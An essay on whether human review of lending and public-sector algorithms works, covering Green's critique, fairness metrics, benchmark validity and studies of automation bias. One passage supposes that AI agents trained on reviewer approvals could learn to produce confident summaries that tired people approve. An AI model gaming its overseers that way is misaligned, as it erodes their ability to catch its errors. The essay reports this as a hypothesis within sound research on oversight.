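Green (2021) gives the best-known version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He writes about governments, but much of his analysis also applies to bank lending. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as a loan officer's judgement when she reviews a file. His criticism does not cover the committee that reads quarterly default figures or the manager who can switch the model off.

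### Forty-one policies

Green searched recent legislation on AI and privacy, academic and news coverage of AI regulation, and documents on controversial risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare. He found 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on the risk assessments. He then sorted them by their central principle:

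- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The most prominent is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Green objects that an official who clicks "approve" without reading may be enough to escape the restriction.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in federal cases with a high impact. Green objects that people often use this discretion badly.
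- Seven require "meaningful" human input. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and that these three abilities either do little to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

The sample isn't random, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. But the documents come from countries as different as Kenya, Brazil and New Zealand, which suggests that faith in human review is widespread.

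### From safeguard to loophole

Green's argument has three steps:

1. Lawmakers let agencies use algorithms in important decisions if a person reviews the output. They assume that this person can spot and correct bad outputs.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.
3. The requirement therefore reassures everyone without removing the danger, and flawed systems gain a legitimacy they have not earned.

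He supports the second step with experiments and field studies in which people followed wrong recommendations and overrode right ones. He also argues more generally that judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. For example, a bank buys a loan model because it predicts default better than its officers do, then asks those officers to catch the model's mistakes. Training helps somewhat, but he finds that it does not eliminate automation bias.

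Green's main example of the third step is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The tool predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias in the tool, so it told judges to use their discretion and required warnings to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if scores do change some sentences.

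Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public objected, the agency described it as only a second opinion for human staff. Green argues that promising human review lets agencies take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame front-line staff for its failures, a pattern that other scholars call the "moral crumple zone".

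He concludes that if an agency trusts an algorithm only if staff frequently override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. That does not always follow for the lending desk, because officers may have information that even a sound model lacks, and no developer can anticipate everything an applicant might put in a letter. His conclusion does hold for known faults, which the AI Act also expects providers to fix through better design where they can.

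Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would not make every system acceptable. An accurate facial recognition system with excellent reviewers would still expand police surveillance, and good review would make it harder to oppose.

### Statements from 2026

Recent critics mostly extend this argument. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They note that European data protection law gives some rights only to people who face a wholly automated decision, so adding a person to the process can reduce an applicant's protection. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

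*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends, much as Green does, that organisations test whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewers get worse with time. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work themselves, and after many requests for approval they stop paying close attention. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the loss of skill alone means that a bank that tests its officers only once, before launch, may be measuring them at their best.

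The paper's remedies include having reviewers record their own decisions before they see the agent's, giving them regular work without AI, and planting errors to see whether they notice. It also warns that employers could misuse this monitoring to judge staff performance.

### Making the institution prove its case

Green would make the institution justify its choice in two stages before it uses the system. He does not want to remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

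In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police use of facial recognition. For the rest, he considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. The table shows the extremes of what he regards as a spectrum.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
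|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. If the results do not show both, the agency must not use the algorithm. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

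In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on a technology's uses and impacts, and the city council discusses the report in public before it votes.

A bank could carry out the first stage much as an agency would. The second stage is harder to transfer because a bank has no council. A regulator could approve the model instead, but borrowers do not elect regulators.

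The remedy also has a drawback, because people keep making the decisions alone until testing is finished. Suppose officers alone refuse 400 creditworthy applicants a year, and officers with the model would refuse 300. Each year of testing then means that 100 more creditworthy people are refused a loan. If the model makes the officers worse, the same delay protects applicants from those extra mistakes. Green puts the burden of proof on the institution, which makes sense where a mistake is hard to reverse, but less sense where the existing human decisions are poor and a trial would be easy to stop.

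### When oversight can work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the evidence as mixed and think it premature to dismiss oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. They take its purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective only if she meets four conditions. For a loan officer, these would be:

- Causal power: she can change the outcome. A button that records her objection but sends the refusal anyway gives her only what they call a "pseudo-option".
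- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the model, the applicant and her own options to recognise a bad recommendation and respond to it.
- Self-control: she can choose what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent harm. A bonus for speed can weaken this intention, and a prejudiced officer may use her power to override approvals she should have left alone.

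The four conditions help a bank find out why review fails. For example, more training will not help an officer who lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues also use the conditions to look for gaps in the AI Act, and find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), identifies another gap in the Act, which concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

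But the four conditions do not answer Green's second step. If an officer overlooks a forged payslip, then almost by definition the officer lacked epistemic access, so no experiment could prove the account wrong. Evidence is still needed to show how often real officers meet all four conditions, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a template that organisations can fill in. They distinguish three types of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces rules and contracts. When they tried the template on a hiring system with two official overseers, they saw a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two. Systemic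 oversight avoids much of Green's criticism, since a data scientist who studies 10,000 decisions does not have to judge any single case better than the model does. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can become symbolic and that real-time oversight of systems with several interacting agents may be infeasible.

Regulators have also begun to clarify what counts as "meaningful" human intervention. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) offered tools for deciding when intervention could meet that standard, but acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined it.

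### Institutions that distrust the overseer

Another reply is to assume that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and to build checks around them. Democracies treat officials this way by limiting terms of office, demanding reasons for decisions and allowing appeals, which gives citizens better grounds for trust. Applied to AI, this approach, called institutional distrust, has six principles: overseers' roles need justification, external auditors should rotate, groups should make some decisions, no single institution should hold too much power, people should be able to challenge outcomes, and the public should see how well the oversight performs.

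The principles can conflict. Changing a bank's auditor every two years makes it harder for the auditor to become too friendly with the lending department, but each new auditor has to learn how the model works. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may protect against one corrupt or careless checker, but two people are usually too few for their errors to cancel out.

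Institutional distrust works better against bad incentives than against lack of competence, and most of Green's evidence concerns competence. A bank could learn from rotating auditors and an appeals process that its officers miss bad recommendations, but these measures would not by themselves make the officers better at spotting them.

### Dignity and the right to be heard

Some people defend human review even if it does not make decisions more accurate. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes the worry that automated systems overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to data points. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* considers a related argument, that people, unlike a mechanical process, can respond to new arguments and information. A scoring model with fixed inputs cannot do this, but a language model can now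 read an applicant's letter and revise its recommendation. Defenders of review therefore increasingly have to argue that being heard by a person matters in itself.

In *Removing the Right to Human Review*, the British campaign group Open Rights Group argues that scrapping Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR would leave individuals to scrutinise life-changing decisions by systems they can neither control nor understand. Green observes that people already carry much of this burden, because they must request a review after the harm has occurred and many don't know how. That is a good reason to make reviews easier to obtain rather than abolish them.

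The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks governments should improve machines rather than replace them with people, unless machine errors prove harder to fix than human ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). His argument addresses the demand for human review on grounds of accuracy, but not an applicant's wish for a hearing. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right to a human decision has failed to protect either accuracy or dignity. He wants the law to provide for human involvement before, after and above the loop, including better ways to contest automated decisions.

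The dignity argument gives little support to the usual review at a lending desk, because an officer who spends four minutes on a file and never speaks to the applicant has not heard her. The argument better supports an appeal, in which the applicant can explain herself to someone with the power to change the result. Suppose officers reverse 90 refusals on appeal, and 40 of those borrowers repay while 50 default. The appeals have then added ten errors overall. A bank that cares only about accuracy would end them, but someone who thinks refused applicants deserve a hearing might accept the extra errors.

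### Facts, values and the frameworks

Whether reviewers catch bad outputs is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between loan files and medical scans. Green also makes the empirical claim that a promise of review leads officials to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. He supports it with cases such as *Loomis* but does not compare agencies with and without a review requirement, so it is less secure than his claim about reviewers. The remaining disputes are mostly about values: which uses are unjust however accurate the system is, who should bear the burden of proof, and how many errors to accept in exchange for a hearing. So a reader could accept all of Green's evidence about reviewers and still reject a public vote on each algorithm.

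Several of the 41 policies he surveyed required agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness before use, but none required them to test people and the algorithm together or to get public approval. Newer frameworks include more of what he calls for, but often only as recommendations.

| What Green asks for | Where a framework comes close | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as social scoring | Green wanted a much longer list than the one in the 2021 proposal |
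| A decision on whether to use the system at all | NIST's Map function prepares an organisation for this decision | NIST's framework is voluntary |
| Evidence before launch that people can oversee the system | NIST calls this vital in high-stakes settings, Spain's AESIA suggests deliberate errors, and the draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias | A binding duty to run such a test, and a pass mark |
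| Checks on oversight after launch | Singapore advises organisations to check regularly that oversight works | Singapore's framework is voluntary too |
| Public review and approval | NIST recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties | Anyone outside the organisation with the power to refuse |

Supervisors could apply part of Green's burden of proof without a new law by not counting human review as a control until a bank shows that its officers catch errors.

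## Can testing replace judgement about metrics and thresholds?

An organisation that doubts its human reviewers may prefer to rely on tests. Software can count a loan model's errors overnight, without the bonus that might sway a reviewer. NIST's March 2022 draft seemed to suggest that measurement alone could be enough to assess characteristics such as accuracy. The bank's loan model is a favourable case for testing because loan repayment is easier to record than most outcomes.

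### From a probability to a refusal

The standard formula for the loan model's cut-off appears in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It starts from the two mistakes the bank can make. A false positive is the refusal of someone who would have repaid, and its cost is C_FP. A false negative is a loan to someone who defaults, and its cost is C_FN. ("Positive" here means that the model predicts default.)

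Suppose an applicant's probability of default is r. Refusing her is a mistake only if she would have repaid, so the expected cost of refusal is (1 − r) × C_FP. Lending to her is a mistake only if she defaults, so its expected cost is r × C_FN. Refusal costs no more than lending when r is at least

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the cut-off t is 0.5. If a default costs four times as much as a wrongful refusal, t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. An applicant with a 30% chance of default gets the loan under the first cut-off but not under the second, although the model is the same.

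The bank can find some of these costs in its accounts. Suppose it earns $2,000 in interest on a loan that a customer repays and loses $8,000 on one that ends in default. Those figures give a cut-off of 0.2, but they include only the bank's own losses. If the bank adds $6,000 for the harm to a creditworthy applicant who loses a shop lease, C_FP rises to $8,000 and the cut-off to 0.5. If it also counts the harm to borrowers who default and are left in debt, the cut-off falls again. Elkan notes that costs need not be money, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the best cut-off for a bank may not be the best one for society. The bank cannot learn from testing the model whose losses to count or how many dollars a lost lease is worth.

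The bank also can't avoid the question by choosing a cut-off directly, because every cut-off implies a ratio of costs. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives a real example from American credit scores in 2003. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 18% chance of default on at least one of a person's accounts over the next 18 to 24 months. By the formula, a lender with that cut-off treats a default as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a wrongful refusal. But the same score corresponded to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan, which makes the ratio about 49. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of default matters before the cut-off can be translated into a ratio of costs.

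Published estimates of the costs may not narrow the choice of threshold much. In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Those ratios give thresholds from 28% to about 6%.

Checking can catch mistakes in the calculation. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, treats a bad loan as five times as costly as a wrongful refusal and gives the cut-off as 1/5. Redoing the calculation shows that the formula gives 1/6. The same kind of check can't show that the ratio should have been three instead of five.

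The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are right, and testing is the right way to check this. Among applicants to whom the model gives a 20% chance of default, about one in five should default. Corbett-Davies and Goel list other conditions that a single cut-off needs, such as that mistakes cost roughly the same for every applicant and that the lender has enough money to lend to everyone who qualifies.

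### Two fairness measures that conflict

Suppose the bank also wants its model to treat two groups of applicants fairly. It could check that a refusal is equally well founded in both groups, or that creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a refusal. Each sounds like a reasonable test of fairness. Chouldechova showed that a model which passes the first cannot have equal error rates across the groups if the groups default at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

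FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the loan model, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: among applicants the model refuses, the share who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate: among people who would default, the share the model approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate: among people who would repay, the share the model refuses.

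The table works through an example with 1,000 applicants in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would default, and the model refuses them | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, and the model refuses them | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

In both groups, 80% of refusals are correct, yet a creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping its PPV at 0.8, but its FNR would then have to be 0.8, so the bank would lend to 400 of the 500 people who would default. It could instead keep the FNR at 0.2 and raise group A's PPV to about 0.94. That would take a more accurate model for group A, and refusals would then be correct more often in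 group A than in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the model never refuses a creditworthy person.

This happened with COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally accurate for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

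Corbett-Davies and Goel think equal error rates are the wrong goal. They would usually have the bank estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, their error rates will differ too, and forcing the rates to match may mean refusing low-risk people in one group or lending to high-risk people in the other. This is a strong argument in lending, because a loan that a borrower cannot repay does the borrower little good. But it is an argument about what fairness requires, and it has exceptions. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept, for instance, that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups.

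They also show how a bank could pass a fairness test while discriminating. Suppose it scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, a given score means the same risk for both groups, so the scores pass. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods.

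*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proves a more general limit on testing. One lender's score might depend partly on a stand-in for ethnicity, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, while another's depends on wealth, which happens to differ between ethnic groups. The proof constructs cases in which scores, outcomes and group membership have the same statistical pattern for both lenders, so no test that uses only those three things can tell the lenders apart. Someone has to look at what goes into the score and decide whether it is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

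### A bias test that may measure reasoning

A bank can at least observe whether borrowers repay, but it has no such record for many properties of the language models it might use to summarise applications. To compare these models, it would probably look at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure.

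One doubtful case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, quote a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled the rankings from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. The researchers add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report for new commercial models. A bank that relied on this score could choose the model that reasons best, believing it to be the least biased.

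Tests of bias also correlate weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues accept that this may be because bias takes several forms, in which case a low correlation does not prove that any one test is bad. But the bank needs to know which form a test covers before it sets a pass mark.

Results also depend on the scoring method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers to harmful requests from 13 open models, then scored the same answers using the methods of five safety benchmarks. For one set of requests, the share of answers rated unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%, depending on the method. The harshest method counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank across methods, but a model that its developers had adapted for finance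 moved across nine positions. All five methods were automatic, but their designers had judged what "unsafe" means before the test began.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the benchmarks agreed much more on some harms than on others. On a scale where 1 means two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated, the average was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. This gives some support to the idea behind NIST's 2022 split, which put privacy among the properties that no automated process could yet measure. But even a good test for fraud does not settle how much help with fraud is too much.

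These weaknesses are common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of the definitions the articles gave for what they were measuring, 47.8% were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since. Still, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for validity as "only beginning to emerge".

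### Measuring what is easy

An organisation can also go wrong by leaving an important risk out of its tests. Speakers raised this repeatedly at a June 2024 workshop on AI risk management, recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people usually measure what is easy rather than what is most important, partly because they prefer concepts they can measure precisely. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind called this a trap and suggested giving priority to risks that affect vulnerable people or large groups. Weidinger's example was how addictive chatbots are, which researchers could study through surveys, interviews and laboratory sessions with users.

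New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. According to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, campaigners who asked why the audits did not cover disability were told that such discrimination would be too hard to measure. An employer could therefore pass its audit with software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Miranda Bogen, from the same organisation, said more generally that choices about measurement help determine what counts as a risk.

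The loan model's data have a similar gap, because the people the bank refuses never get the chance to repay. The bank could find out how many would repay by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it approves 100 applicants to whom the model gives a 25% chance of default, just above the cut-off of 20%. If only 15 default, the model overestimates the risk for people like them. If 25 do, the model was right and the bank has lost $50,000 (25 losses of $8,000, less $2,000 in interest from each of the other 75). At the workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton recommended randomised trials for a related reason, that a good prediction in banking or medicine does not always lead to a good decision. A trial can measure the bank's wrongful refusals, but someone must decide whether that information is worth risking $50,000.

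### What fixed criteria do well

The case for testing is strongest once people have chosen the metric and the limit, because software can then apply them every night without a meeting. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told the National Academies workshop that automated evaluations are cheap and fast, so developers can repeat them after each small change to a system. A committee could not review a system that often. In an example from Avanade's notes on NIST's first draft, the manager of a customer-service chatbot might launch a review once 20 customers a day ask for a human.

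Fixed limits also make a bad result harder to excuse afterwards, which is the appeal of the objective acceptance criteria in the draft European standard prEN 18228. NIST's Playbook similarly suggests defining acceptable limits for a system's performance and what to do when the system exceeds them.

Precise criteria make results steadier too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods with strict thresholds and explicit instructions varied less from one set of requests to another. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. It also cites a review for the European Commission that lists gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. A supplier that knows the limit can adjust its model to pass the test without making the model better for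 applicants.

A good criterion also accounts for chance. Suppose the limit on wrongful refusals is 6%, and a test on 400 people known to be creditworthy finds that the model refuses 20 of them, or 5%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The model passes if the bank looks only at the estimate, but fails if the whole range must be under 6%. Statisticians can make the range more reliable, and NIST has demonstrated a method for doing so with 22 language models and three benchmarks. Before seeing the result, the bank should still decide how sure it needs to be.

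### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers can make progress on it by testing the benchmarks themselves. A benchmark deserves more trust if it agrees with other tests of the same property, differs from tests of other properties, and predicts what happens in real use. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) presents a statistical model that estimates the abilities behind a collection of benchmark scores, accounting for each language model's size and for errors in the benchmarks. Its estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also want developers to choose their evaluation method in advance and report whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable ways of scoring.

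A bank can use the same approach to find out how much its own judgement matters. Suppose everyone on its risk committee agrees that a default is at least as costly as a wrongful refusal, and at most nine times as costly. The cut-off for refusing a loan must then lie between a 10% and a 50% risk of default. Whichever member prevails, the bank will lend to an applicant with a 4% risk and refuse one with a 70% risk. If 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants fall outside the disputed range, the committee's disagreement affects only the other 1,000. A more accurate model would probably move more applicants out of that range.

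More data about repayment would not end the argument over those who remain. The committee members could agree on every applicant's probability of default and still disagree about how bad it is to lose a shop lease. Two people could also accept every figure in the table above but want to equalise different rates. To show that testing alone is enough, its supporters would need a metric and a threshold that people with different values all accept. That may be possible for a narrow technical property, such as whether a program gives the same output twice for the same input, but it is hard to imagine for lending. A regulator could fix the ratio of costs for every bank, and the banks' software could then apply it without further debate, but the regulator's staff would first have to judge how bad it is to lose a lease.

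## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In most experiments, people who review AI output catch some of its errors but also overturn some correct answers. A bank's loan model, for example, will misjudge some applicants wherever the bank sets its cut-off, and the bank relies on its officers to notice. To tell whether the officers improve the model's decisions, the bank needs to know how often they correct its errors and how often they overturn decisions that were right.

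### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the model errs at rate e, the officers catch a share d of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors the officers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. The table shows what happens to 1,000 files when the model is wrong 5% of the time.

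| | d = 40%, f = 2% | d = 80%, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the officers correct | 20 | 40 |
| Errors the officers miss | 30 | 10 |
| Correct outputs the officers overturn | 19 | about 5 |
| Errors after review | 49 (4.9%) | about 15 (1.5%) |

The officers in the first column read 1,000 files and leave the bank with one error fewer. Review helps only if officers correct more errors than they introduce, so d/f must be greater than (1 − e)/e. With a 5% error rate, they must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the supplier improves the model until it errs only 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Officers who were useful last year can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if they read just as carefully. (The formula counts all errors equally. A bank that thinks a default is four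 times as bad as a wrongful refusal would weight them accordingly.)

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a related model:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. If every uncaught failure causes harm, P(H | F, A) is 1 − d. Their credit example has 1,000 applications a month, a 3% failure rate and a loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. They assume that 85% of failures go uncaught with minimal oversight and 15% with human review. Review then cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000, at a cost of perhaps $100,000 in staff and delays.

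This model has no equivalent of f, because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when the system fails, so it may overstate the benefit of review. If reviewers also overturned 2% of the 970 sound decisions, they would add about 19 errors. If each also cost $50,000, the monthly saving would fall from $1,050,000 to about $80,000, which is less than the review costs. The 85% catch rate is also an assumption, and several experiments have found much lower rates.

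### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

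Most of those systems predated generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers experiments on generative AI and will update itself as new ones appear. The October 2026 edition has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and it shows the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

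The results varied widely, and many of the experiments involved writing or other creative work rather than review. Still, they show how a bank could easily conclude that its officers improve on the model's decisions just because they decide better with the model than without it. To find out whether they do, the bank has to compare the decisions officers make with the model's help to the model's own.

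*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In a study of skin conditions, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

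The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When CORA was wrong, the physicians still finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, so d was 34%. When CORA was right, they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, so f was about 10%. The physicians would have done better to accept every answer CORA gave, because rejecting its advice lost them 67 correct answers and gained them only 31.

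### When people follow wrong advice

Rejecting good advice did the most damage in that study, but research on oversight has concentrated on automation bias. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

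Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias. This is a reason to give review to experienced staff. It is weak evidence that an afternoon's training would help a new loan officer, since years of practice also teach people to make the judgement themselves.

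Explaining the AI's advice to reviewers is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and after being told how the algorithm worked. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

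Yet *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. Both findings could be true. An explanation may make people more willing to accept advice without helping them notice when it is wrong. This would raise their average score if the advice is usually right.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases where they thought a source supported it, and in 34% where they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 where they did not. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have read a source generously because they already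 found the answer plausible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. Bank software discourages overrides in the same way if an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to override it. Many banks could fix this cheaply by asking for a short reason in both cases, which would remove the difference in effort.

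*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading tissue samples, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. It did seem to pull participants' answers further towards the AI's wrong ones.

That 7% is much milder than the collapse that Dratsch and colleagues found, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as people paid to guess whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

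*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings were worse because a pathologist adopted its error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics, where some doctors received a chatbot's report. Software could barely distinguish their notes from those of the other doctors, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the report but doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

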